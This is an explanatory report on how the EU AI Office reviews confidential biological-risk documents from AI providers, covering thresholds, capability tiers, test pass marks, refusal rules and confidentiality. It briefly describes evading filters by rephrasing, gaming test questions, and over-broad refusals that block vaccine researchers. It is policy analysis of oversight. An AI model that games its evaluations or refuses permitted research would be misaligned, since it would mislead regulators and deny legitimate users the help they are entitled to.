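# Confidential review of biological risk documents by the EU AI Office

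## The law, the AI Office and the meaning of a biological hazard criterion

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force on 1 August 2024. It requires the companies that develop the most capable AI models to assess whether those models could cause large-scale harm, and to reduce the risk. The harms lawmakers had in mind include help with biological weapons. The companies account for this work to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Office reads their documents in confidence, and the public sees at most a summary.

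Much in those documents depends on a rule for what counts as dangerous biology. A company needs this rule to decide whether its model is too capable to release without extra protection and which questions the model should refuse. A rule that is too loose lets real hazards through, while one that is too broad makes the model useless to people who study vaccines or crop disease. Outsiders can't check the rule because they can't read it, so much depends on whether a regulator reading in private can tell a sound rule from a bad one.

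### Which models fall under the law

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do many different jobs, and other firms can build it into their own products. Article 3(63) of the Act defines such a model by its "significant generality" and its competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks", but nobody has a way to measure either. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore provide a substitute test. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or make images or video from text.

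The Commission chose training compute because it combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data in one number that a company can estimate. The threshold is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on a large body of data. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy and allows exceptions in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations. A model that does not meet the criterion can still qualify if, "exceptionally", it shows real generality. The Commission's interpretation does not bind courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission has announced that it will enforce the Act according to its own interpretation.

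The heavier duties apply to a smaller group, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to "high-impact capabilities" and has effects on public health, security or society that can spread at scale. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. In a Q&A that predates the guidelines, the European Commission gave lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons as an example of systemic risk.

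Most models enter this group because the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above this threshold, though their makers have since surpassed all four. The provider (the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market under its own name) must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Providers allocate computing power long before a training run ends, so the notice can be due before the model is finished. The notice contains the compute estimate, to two significant figures, and the method behind it.

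A provider may argue in its notification that its model carries no systemic risk despite the amount of compute used to train it. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the European Commission considers the argument. The Commission has ruled out existing or planned safeguards as grounds for removing a model from the systemic-risk category. Training a model to refuse dangerous biology questions therefore counts only towards the provider's duty to reduce systemic risk.

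The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, the body of independent experts that advises the Office. To do so, it must find that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, taking into account criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. A provider can request a reassessment no earlier than six months after designation and must give new reasons.

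### What providers owe, and from when

Article 53 of the EU AI Act, *Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, applies to all such providers. A provider must keep technical documentation that covers training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also provide documentation to firms that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk. The confidentiality rules of Article 78 cover everything the Office obtains under Article 53.

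Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists in plain terms. The provider must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the Office;
- protect the model and the machines it runs on against theft and tampering.

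There is no biological threshold anywhere in that list. A provider has to work out for itself what "assess" means for a pathogen.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The Office promised that, during that year, it would treat signatories of its Code of Practice who did not fully comply as acting in good faith. Its powers to demand information, test models, order measures and impose fines began on 2 August 2026, so as of October 2026 it has had them for about two months. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described 2 August as the day Brussels became the world's top AI regulator. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

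### The Code of Practice and who has signed it

Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice to fill in what the Act leaves vague, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider of general-purpose models, while its third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the few whose models carry systemic risk. CSET explains that under this chapter a signatory must always assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, along with loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The signatory sets out its general method in a standing document called a Framework and applies that method to each model in a Model Report.

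Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, only compliance with harmonised standards, the formal European technical standards that are meant to replace the Code, brings a presumption of conformity. For a signatory, the Commission will concentrate on whether it keeps to the Code, will trust it somewhat more, and may count its efforts in its favour when setting a fine. CSET and *AI Act* (2025), by the law firm UGGC Avocats, both overstate this benefit by describing it as a "presumption" of conformity or compliance, which would mean that the Office had to assume that a signatory obeys the law.

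A signatory has promised to set criteria, justify them and apply them but, as CSET points out, it still chooses the level of risk it accepts. Its signature does not show that any particular judgement it makes about biology is sound.

In September 2026, the Commission's list had 21 signatories to the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Several of the others are small firms with no model near the systemic-risk threshold, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing explains that the safety chapter is optional for them. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, a decision that Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported on 31 July 2025. It must show compliance on transparency and copyright some other way.

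Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice on 18 July 2025. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice* reports that Meta cited legal uncertainty and measures that go beyond the Act. Meta did join an EU code in July 2026, according to Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*, but that code covers the labelling of AI-generated content, not biological risk. The large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are also missing from the list of signatories, though their absence is not a public refusal.

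A provider that does not sign the Code has the same duties under the Act. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance and report its measures to the Office. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the provider's own measures with those in the Code, which makes the Code a benchmark even for providers that rejected it. The Commission also warns that these providers may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office will know less about how they work.

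### Capability tiers, pass marks and content rules

A "biological hazard criterion" is any rule a provider uses to decide what counts as dangerous biological capability or content. Such rules come in three layers. To illustrate them with a harmless subject, suppose that sourdough baking were dangerous and a provider had to keep its model from teaching it.

A capability tier describes how much a model can do before stated safeguards become necessary. A tier for sourdough might read: "The model enables a person who has never baked to produce a good loaf, where cookbooks and the internet would not have been enough." Signatories must put such tiers in their Frameworks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the tiers must be quantifiable, at least one must lie beyond what the provider's models have reached, and the provider must leave a safety margin.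 The margin allows for capabilities that emerge after testing, capabilities that testers failed to elicit, and users who get around the safeguards. The provider fixes the tiers in advance so it cannot loosen them when a release date is near.

A test pass mark specifies the result at which a model counts as meeting the description. The provider might give 100 beginners the model and another 100 only the internet, and decide that the model has reached the tier if the first group bakes good loaves at least 20 percentage points more often. This is an uplift study, which measures how much better people do with the model than with other resources. Or the provider might use 100 written questions and set the pass mark at 80 correct answers. The Code permits either kind of evidence, along with adversarial testing, simulations and proxy tasks that stand in for restricted subjects.

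A content rule applies to individual texts. An example is "Refuse to explain how to keep a starter alive, but answer questions about the history of bread." A provider can use such a rule to screen its data before training begins, to train the model on what to refuse, or to filter questions and answers while the model is in use.

Each layer can defeat the purpose of the one above it, and a person who reads only the tier would not notice. The sourdough tier is sensible enough, but with a pass mark of 98 correct answers, a model could teach most beginners to bake a loaf and still count as harmless. A content rule that catches every text with the word "yeast" would stop some bakers, but also brewers and doctors who treat yeast infections.

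### Why the lower layers stay secret, and what that costs

Providers commonly publish their tiers but keep much of the underlying detail confidential, partly to prevent evasion. Someone who knows which terms trigger a filter can rephrase the question, and a developer who has the test questions can train a model to do well or badly on them. The details can also be hazardous themselves. A precise list of what to delete from the training data shows readers what is worth finding, and the answer key to a good test of dangerous knowledge contains that knowledge. Providers also have a commercial interest in confidentiality because tests are expensive to build.

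These reasons for confidentiality are strong for question sets, answer keys and lists of terms. They are much weaker for a bare number such as "80 out of 100", from which an attacker would learn almost nothing about biology but a critic could learn quite a lot about the provider. They are also weaker for the rule behind a publicly available filter, because a patient user can partly work out the rule from the filter's refusals.

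Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to notice that a rule is too loose until somebody exploits it, or that it is too broad, because the people affected are scattered. A virologist who gets a refusal cannot tell whether the rule was deliberate or clumsy and turns to another tool, and no one outside the provider can add up the cases. CSET found that the Code's narrow terms for publication "significantly" reduce public scrutiny, since signatories need to publish summaries only where a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market, and then only as far as that helps to assess or mitigate the risk. Company disclosures have already helped outside reviewers find gaps. By July 2025, reviewers using them had found that acceptable-risk thresholds were almost universally undefined at the leading companies, and that fewer than half of the firms reviewed in one assessment reported substantive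 testing for dangers such as biological terrorism.

### Models trained only on biological data

All this applies only if a model falls under the law, which is disputed for one class of models with obvious biological relevance. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, is a family of models trained on proteins. It works with a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and function. A user supplies the known parts and the model fills in the rest, so researchers can design proteins that do not occur in nature. ESM3 comes in three sizes, with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, and users can access the other two through an interface with safety filtering.

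The obstacle is the word "language" in the European Commission's criterion. The Commission counts code as text and speech as audio. It says it chose language because models that generate it can "communicate, store knowledge, and reason" with it, and because no other modality confers such a range of capabilities. Its examples of models out of scope include those built only to play chess or to model "physical systems", but it does not mention proteins.

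*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that ESM3 escapes meaningful regulation on this reading, and that it should not. In its argument from harm, the paper divides a biological attack into seven steps, from intention to release, and judges that ESM3 could plausibly make four of them easier. Drawing on Sandberg and Nelson (2020), it argues that small gains at several steps add up. To take invented figures, if an attacker has a 50 per cent chance at each of the seven steps, the whole attack succeeds about once in 128 attempts. If the chance at four of those steps rises to 70 per cent, it succeeds about once in 33.

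They argue that the Act can be read either way on whether a biological model can count as general-purpose, and that the Commission chose the wrong reading. Recital 98 treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training as general, which would include even the small ESM3. Recital 99 gives text, audio, images and video as typical examples, which suggests that lawmakers had something broader than protein design in mind. But Annex XIII, which sets out the criteria for designation, names biological sequences as a type of input and output. Including them would be odd if no model that works with them could qualify.

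Melissa Hopkins (2025), of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, had reached a similar view in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*. She argues that language models may let more people attempt an attack, while biological models could make any attack worse. In her view, the Office could bring biological models under the law either by declaring that protein sequences are a language or by treating a model that performs many different tasks within biology as general enough for the exception. She wants published guidance for the whole class, because deciding model by model would be inconsistent and would miss any model that nobody brought to the Office.

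The argument that protein sequences are a language looks weaker than the argument from generality. If any string of symbols with a grammar is a language, then so is chess notation, and the Commission has put chess models out of scope. According to a repost of an early European Commission Q&A, a model can be general within a single modality "if the modality is flexible enough", although the modalities the Q&A lists are again text, audio, images and video.

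The published compute figures for ESM3 also conflict. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 training operations to the smallest model, whereas Hopkins gives 10^24 for the largest. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token (unit of training data). For the smallest model, with 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens that Qureshi and colleagues report, this gives about 6.5 × 10^21, and it would take about fifteen passes over the data to reach even 10^23. For the largest, with 98 billion parameters, it gives 4.5 × 10^23, which a few passes would bring up to the published figure. That figure therefore almost certainly belongs to the largest model. The smallest model, which anyone can download and which worries Qureshi and colleagues most, probably fails the compute test as well as the language test, so a ruling that proteins are language would not by itself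 bring it into scope.

The case against coverage rests partly on doubt about the danger. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that today's biological tools are highly capable but unlikely to add to real-world risk, and that there are too few robust models of that risk to assess it well. The disagreement is mainly about the steps that software does not affect, such as getting materials and doing the laboratory work. If those steps defeat nearly every attacker, a fourfold gain elsewhere multiplies a very small chance of success. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their chain combines these practical barriers into a single step, and that their ratings are subjective and untested by measurement. Critics also fear that coverage would hinder useful research. Hopkins replies that the strictest duties would reach only the most powerful models and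 that the Act exempts models developed solely for science. That answers part of the concern, but the exemption would not cover a commercial model that many laboratories rely on.

Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission use its existing powers to designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk, and revise the guidelines to match. The Commission would have to find both that ESM3 is general-purpose and that it poses systemic risk, because it can designate only general-purpose models. They also suggest amending the Act so that a model could be classed as a systemic risk without being general-purpose, which would be more durable but much slower. Outside the Act, they look to export controls and the proposed European Biotech Act. Under the Commission's current reading of the Act, the provider of a protein model does not have to give the Office a biological risk assessment, however capable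 the model is at biology.

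## What a provider must write down and send about biological risk

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains ten commitments, which cover a model's life from the Framework to the records that a signatory keeps after release. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's web copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. For biology, the main question is which criteria (tiers, pass marks and content rules) appear in the documents that the Office receives.

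### The biological risk that every signatory must assess

A signatory must treat the four risks in Appendix 1.4 of the Code as systemic risks, though it can judge for itself whether its model poses others, such as risks to privacy or the environment. One of the four is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents. The definition includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved", at any stage from the design of a weapon to its use. A provider that tests only whether its model helps beginners get further therefore misses the second of these, because a model can also help an expert cause greater harm. The definition also covers accidents, such as those caused by a careless laboratory.

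Under Measure 2.2, the signatory develops scenarios for each risk, in "appropriate" number and detail. In the sourdough example, a scenario might be: "A person who has never baked, with a home kitchen and two free weekends, asks the model for help." The scenarios determine how hard the tests are, because Appendix 3.2 requires testers to be at least as good at drawing capabilities out of the model as the misusers in the scenario. If the provider imagines only a lone amateur, its testers can stop much earlier than if it had imagined a well-funded team.

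The signatory then gathers background information, for example from the scientific literature and interviews with experts. It tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be in words instead of numbers. One of the Code's examples is a matrix entry that reads "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high".

### Tiers and safety margins

For most risks, a signatory may use other acceptance criteria if capability tiers are unsuitable. Measure 4.1 does not allow this for the four specified risks, which include CBRN, so every signatory must have capability tiers for CBRN. But the Code treats CBRN as one risk and does not require a separate tier for biology.

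The Framework describes and justifies each tier, with a "high-level description" of the safeguards that the tier triggers. It also estimates when the signatory will have a model beyond the highest tier its models have reached. If the signatory finds a risk unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

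Tiers must be "measurable", which the Code's glossary does not define. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares companies' policies with the Code, gives the requirement as "clear and measurable thresholds", and artificialintelligenceact.eu's overview uses "quantifiable", but neither "clear" nor "quantifiable" appears in the final text of Measure 4.1. Since a signatory may express its risk estimates in words, it could argue that a tier needs no number either. Still, two competent teams with the same test results should at least agree on whether a model has reached a tier. To do so, they would need to know whom the model helps, what those people would otherwise use, and how often they have to succeed.

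Some tiers do pass this test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary company. In that framework, a model reaches the tier for cyberattacks when it can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. An outsider could disagree with the eight-hour threshold but would know what to measure. METR concedes that its tier descriptions do not always include a method of measurement, and the Code does not prescribe any of these descriptions.

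The signatory must also apply a safety margin, whose size the Code leaves open. For example, a provider that believes a model becomes dangerous at 80 correct answers out of 100 might add safeguards at 70. The margin has to reflect, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been in the past, so a provider whose earlier tests missed something should widen it.

### Whether the published tiers are measurable

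By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best public guide to what biological risk tiers look like, though the documents these companies send to the Office may be more detailed.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary of its Framework under the Code. OpenAI (2026) released it on 28 May and said its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The summary has three CBRN tiers. At Tier 1, the model offers "minimal advantage" over public information, or minor help to experts. At Tier 2, it provides "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to "create known biological or chemical threats". At Tier 3, it can either enable an expert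 to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector" or, when connected to tools, complete the whole process of making a biological threat "without human intervention".

Tier 2 answers two of the three questions reasonably well. A novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and the baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The fixed year is useful because, with a moving baseline, each model could look harmless if the previous one was nearly as dangerous. Suppose 10 in 100 novices would succeed at a task with the tools of 2021, 25 with the AI models already on sale and 30 with a new model. The success rate with the new model is 20 percentage points above the 2021 baseline but only 5 above the rate with its competitors.

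Tier 2 doesn't specify what share of novices must succeed. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks the safety practices of AI companies, found the same problem in the "High" threshold of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Its article *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that the threshold could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. OpenAI's examples of the tiers don't resolve this. Those for Tier 1 include troubleshooting common failures and giving "step-by-step procedural guidance with specific parameters", while those for Tier 2 include detailed information and successful troubleshooting, so a team could place a borderline model in either tier.

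OpenAI sets levels of test performance in advance as signs that a model may have reached a tier, but the final decision is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A decent argument for this is that a test can turn out to be faulty, and a company bound to a number would have to follow it anyway. OpenAI has also used its discretion cautiously, treating models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. But the same discretion would let a company explain away a bad result, and an outsider could not tell whether it had done so.

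Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) sets one threshold for known weapons and another for novel ones. A model reaches the first if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". An undergraduate science degree is an example of a basic technical background. The policy does not quantify "significantly" or give a baseline for this threshold.

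For novel weapons, the model must be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. Footnotes make this more precise than OpenAI's Tier 3. The users are a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The weapon must have the potential to do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

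Even so, nobody can run the experiment that this threshold describes, since it would mean asking a team to build such a weapon. Anthropic has to infer from safer tests whether a model meets the threshold, and it admits that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide this. That admission would fit poorly in a document that must contain measurable tiers and describe how they are used. But the policy is voluntary, and Anthropic handles legal duties in separate documents. One of these, the Frontier Compliance Framework, was written for a Californian law and has its own tiers.

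The wording of a threshold can also change. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* from ConductAtlas, a third-party record of company policies. Anthropic described the new text, which concerns replacing specialists, as a clarification, but to an outsider it sounds like a higher bar than helping a team that already has experts. Under Measure 1.3 of the Code, a signatory that makes such a change in its Framework must record how and why in a changelog, which the Office can question.

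Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, uses two kinds of level for CBRN risks. The company traces the main paths by which a model could lead to severe harm and defines a Critical Capability Level as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause it. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, for "significant risks that may manifest at a lower capability threshold". A model that has reached neither level counts as acceptable without further safeguards, so it matters a great deal where the levels are set.

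Google DeepMind measures its critical levels by setting "alert thresholds" below each one. These thresholds may draw on test results and expert opinion. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company investigates, and if it concludes the model is still far from the critical level, it may update the threshold. This is sensible when a test was too easy, but it means a threshold can move after a model has reached it. The company acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

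All these tiers are measurable in the weak sense that tests can provide evidence about them. The biological tiers of OpenAI and Anthropic, as published, are not measurable in the stronger sense that two teams with the same results would reach the same verdict. The Office can demand more, because the signatory must justify its tiers and explain how it uses them.

### Safeguards and the cost of excessive ones

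Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as attempts to trick the model or retrain it. The Code's examples include data filters, refusal training, output filters and limiting access to vetted users. None is compulsory, since the choice depends on how the provider releases the model. For example, an output filter on the provider's servers cannot stop someone who downloads the model and runs it without the filter.

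The Code addresses excessive caution only in its preamble. Recital (f) encourages methods that work by "mitigating biosecurity risks without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and acknowledges that such precision takes more effort. No measure requires providers to count how many legitimate questions a model refuses. Signatories must describe the limitations of their safeguards, but the Code's example of a limitation is a training method that makes bad behaviour harder to detect later. Refusing a virologist's legitimate questions is also a limitation, yet a provider could leave it out and still claim to have followed the text.

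### What the Model Report contains and what stays on file

In the Model Report, the signatory must give a "detailed justification" for considering the risks acceptable, including its safety margins, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail (Measure 7.2). It must supply all test results that matter for understanding the risks, along with descriptions of the tasks, the scoring and the methods for drawing out the model's capabilities, and comparisons with human performance where applicable (Measure 7.3). It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from the model at full capability. The report must include random samples of the model's answers and any available reports from external evaluators.

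No measure explicitly mentions a pass mark, but a signatory probably could not justify its decision in detail, including its safety margin, without giving the score at which it would have decided differently. The Office should therefore receive tiers, results and pass marks without having to ask.

Content rules are different because a signatory may keep the exact rule that separates a permitted biology question from a forbidden one until the Office asks for it. Measure 7.1 requires the signatory to list the "topics on which the model is intended to refuse instructions", and "biological weapons" counts as a topic. Measure 7.3 requires "a description" of all safeguards, whereas Measure 10.1 requires the signatory to keep "a detailed description" of them and hand it over on request. The drafters evidently chose this wording deliberately, because they made the same distinction for the model's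 architecture, which needs a "high-level description" in the Report and a "detailed description" on file.

A signatory must explain in the Report how its safeguards meet the standard of robustness, and it can hardly do so without describing some of what they are meant to stop. Tests of the safeguards count as model evaluations, so their results and scoring belong in the Report, and a scoring guide for harmful answers is close to a content rule. The signatory must also provide the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The Office therefore gets a biology rule word for word if the signatory puts it in the system prompt, but may get only a topic heading if the signatory trains the same rule into the model.

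| Criterion | Measures | Unasked or on request | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk tier | 1.1, 4.1 | Unasked, in the Framework | Not allowed |
| Safety margin | 4.1, 7.2 | Unasked, in the Report | Only where national security law requires it |
| Test pass mark | 7.2, 7.3 | Unasked, by implication | Only where national security law requires it |
| Test questions and scoring | 7.3, 10.1 | Description and samples unasked; more on request | National security law for the Report; no rule for records on request |
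| List of refused topics | 7.1 | Unasked | Only where national security law requires it |
| Rule in the system prompt | 7.1 | Unasked, in full | Only where national security law requires it |
| Detailed refusal rules | 7.1, 7.3, 10.1 | Principles and description unasked; detail on request | National security law for the Report; no rule for records on request |
| Rule of a training-data filter | 7.1, 7.3, 10.1 | Description unasked; detail on request | National security law for the Report; no rule for records on request |
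| Rule of an input or output filter | 7.3, 10.1 | Description unasked; detail on request | National security law for the Report; no rule for records on request |

Under Measure 10.1, a signatory must describe a filter in detail, but it could argue that the description need not include the list of terms or the examples from which the filter learned. The signatory must also be able to show, on request, the key decisions in its risk assessment and its reasons for relying on a particular practice, but it need not hold this material in one place before the Office asks.

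### Deadlines

Suppose that an invented signatory, Larch, notifies the Commission on Monday 3 May 2027 that its new model has crossed the compute threshold. Larch must then confirm its Framework, which means obtaining the necessary internal approvals, within four weeks (by 31 May) or at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, whichever is earlier. The Office must have the Framework within five business days of confirmation, so by 7 June at the latest. The Office should therefore be able to read the biological tiers at least a week before release, whatever the release date.

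Larch releases the model on 6 September, and the Model Report is due by then. The Code gives the Office no time to read the Report before the release and does not require the Office's approval. If the Office considers Larch to be acting in good faith, Larch may deliver the Report up to 15 business days late, by 27 September. It must then send an interim Report without delay, with its justification for proceeding and any news that changes the wider risk landscape. Larch can leave the test results and the description of safeguards for the full Report, so the public could be using the model for three weeks before the Office sees its biological test results.

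While the model is among Larch's most capable, Larch must send the Office an updated Report at least every six months, so by 6 March 2028. It is excused if the model's capabilities, propensities (behavioural tendencies) and affordances (such as access to tools) have not changed, or if a more capable model will follow within a month. Larch must update the Report sooner if something seriously undermines its justification, such as a serious incident or a better testing method. If Larch makes a change to the model that calls for an update, it must finish the update before releasing the change. Larch must reassess its Framework every 12 months and keep the detailed records under Measure 10.1 for at least ten years after release, so until at least September 2037.

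OpenAI describes the six-monthly duty a little more loosely than the Code does. It promises to "determine whether to update" the Report every six months and sees no need to update it if capabilities have not "materially" changed. The Code's exception omits "materially" and also requires that the model's propensities and affordances be unchanged. A model with the same knowledge of biology but new access to laboratory software would need an updated Report under the Code, but might not under OpenAI's summary.

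### How biological evidence can be missing

A signatory must give the Office its Framework "unredacted", with no exceptions. For the Model Report, Measure 7.7 allows only redactions that are "required by national security laws to which Signatories are subject". A provider therefore cannot redact a passage just because it is commercially valuable or because the provider considers it hazardous. The law need not be European, so an American signatory could have to withhold results under American law. The Code does not require it to name the law or describe what it has removed. The Office might then know from the Framework exactly what a tier means but have no way to check the claim that the model is below it.

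For classified materials, Measure 3.2 accepts stand-in tests, in which testers give the model a harmless task that calls for similar skills. The score goes into the Report in full, but the Office cannot easily tell whether the stand-in is a good one, because the people who could compare it with the real task may not be allowed to say. The Code's requirement of "external validity" helps somewhat, since a signatory can meet it by documenting how the test differs from real conditions. The problem is probably worse for nuclear weapons than for biology. OpenAI notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and it concentrates its own testing on biological threats.

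The third gap comes from an exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Under Appendix 2 of the European Commission's Code, the signatory picks a safe reference model that it knows well and has no reasonable grounds to consider unacceptable. The reference must have gone through the full process, with a Report to the Office, or have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter was published in July 2025. The new model qualifies if it adds no materially different risk scenario, scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and has no known difference that could materially increase the risk. Removing a biology filter could be such a difference, in which case the new model would not qualify even if its scores matched the reference's.

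If a model qualifies on a given risk, the signatory must still write a Model Report that gives reasons for the comparison, but it does not need external evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies on every risk, the signatory can also skip the six-monthly updates and does not have to publish a summary. These exemptions make sense for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, because evaluating it would take up the time of scarce biologists.

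The exemption has two weak points. A reference model from before July 2025 may never have had a biological assessment that the Office could read. The signatory is also allowed to disregard "minor increases" in capability that do not materially raise the risk. If each new model could serve as the reference for the next, and each scored two points higher on a biology test, the fifth would score ten points above the original even though no single increase had looked important. The Code requires a newer reference model to have completed "the full" assessment process. This may be meant to prevent such a buildup, but it is unclear whether a model that used the exemption meets the requirement. If a reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or carry out the work it skipped.

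Small and medium-sized signatories, finally, may reduce the level of detail in their Reports as far as their size and capacity make this necessary.

### An invented case

Larch's model has reached a tier at which it could help beginners with dangerous biology, so the company has added three safeguards. Before training, a program scored every document for hazardous biology on a scale from 0 to 1, and Larch deleted those above 0.7. Larch then trained the model to refuse dangerous questions, using a 40-page guide with examples. An output classifier, a separate program that scores each answer before the user sees it, blocks any that score above 0.9.

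The Framework contains the tier and perhaps one sentence about the safeguards Larch uses at this level, which are filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, and screening its answers with a classifier. In the Report, the data filter appears in the outline of how Larch built the model and again in the description of safeguards. The refusal training appears as a set of principles and an entry in the list of refused topics. Larch also describes the classifier, how it withstands attack, and its limitations. It must also report the tests that show how well these safeguards work.

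Larch does not have to include the figures 0.7 and 0.9 in the Report. They belong in the detailed description that Larch keeps on file, along with the categories that the scoring programs recognise. It is less clear where the 40-page guide belongs. Larch would have to describe it in detail if the Office asked, but could offer a summary and say that this satisfies Measure 10.1. The Office might have to make a formal request for information to get the guide itself.

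Suppose the guide mistakenly omits a whole category of dangerous question. Larch's testers used the same guide to write 1,000 hazardous test questions, so the test omits that category too. The safeguards stop 990 of the 1,000, and Larch reports a success rate of 99 per cent.

Suppose instead that the guide covers everything but is far too broad. The safeguards again stop 990 of the 1,000 hazardous questions, but they would also stop 400 of 1,000 ordinary questions from vaccine researchers. Larch has never tested them on ordinary questions because no measure clearly requires it. Its Report again shows 99 per cent, and the Office would have to ask for the guide, or question the model itself, to find out whether the guide was too broad or had the earlier fault.

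## How the Office must keep the documents secret

Larch's competitors would like to read its 40-page guide to refusals, and an attacker could search it for gaps. If the Office obtained the guide, Article 78 of the AI Act, on confidentiality, would govern what the Office may do with it.

Article 78 has applied since 2 August 2025, a year before the Act's general starting date, because Article 113(b) groups it with the chapter on general-purpose models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* both give this date. Documents that providers sent in the first year, when the Commission could not yet impose fines, therefore had the same protection as those they send now.

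### The duties in Article 78

Article 78(1) of the AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, binds the Commission, the national market surveillance authorities that police AI products, the notified bodies that certify them, and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation". A biologist whom the Office hires to read a Model Report belongs to the last group. All of them must protect intellectual property and trade secrets, public and national security, classified information, legal proceedings, and the effective implementation of the Act. The last of these gives the Office a reason to keep its own test questions from providers.

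Articles 53(7) and 55(3) apply these rules to everything the authorities obtain under Articles 53 and 55, including trade secrets. Most biological criteria fall under Article 55 because they are part of assessing systemic risk.

The Act's protection of trade secrets has an exception, taken from Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive. It covers, among others, people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest. An employee who disclosed that Larch had hidden a failed biology test might rely on it. But the exception applies only to trade secrets, so it would not excuse publishing the dangerous answers from that test.

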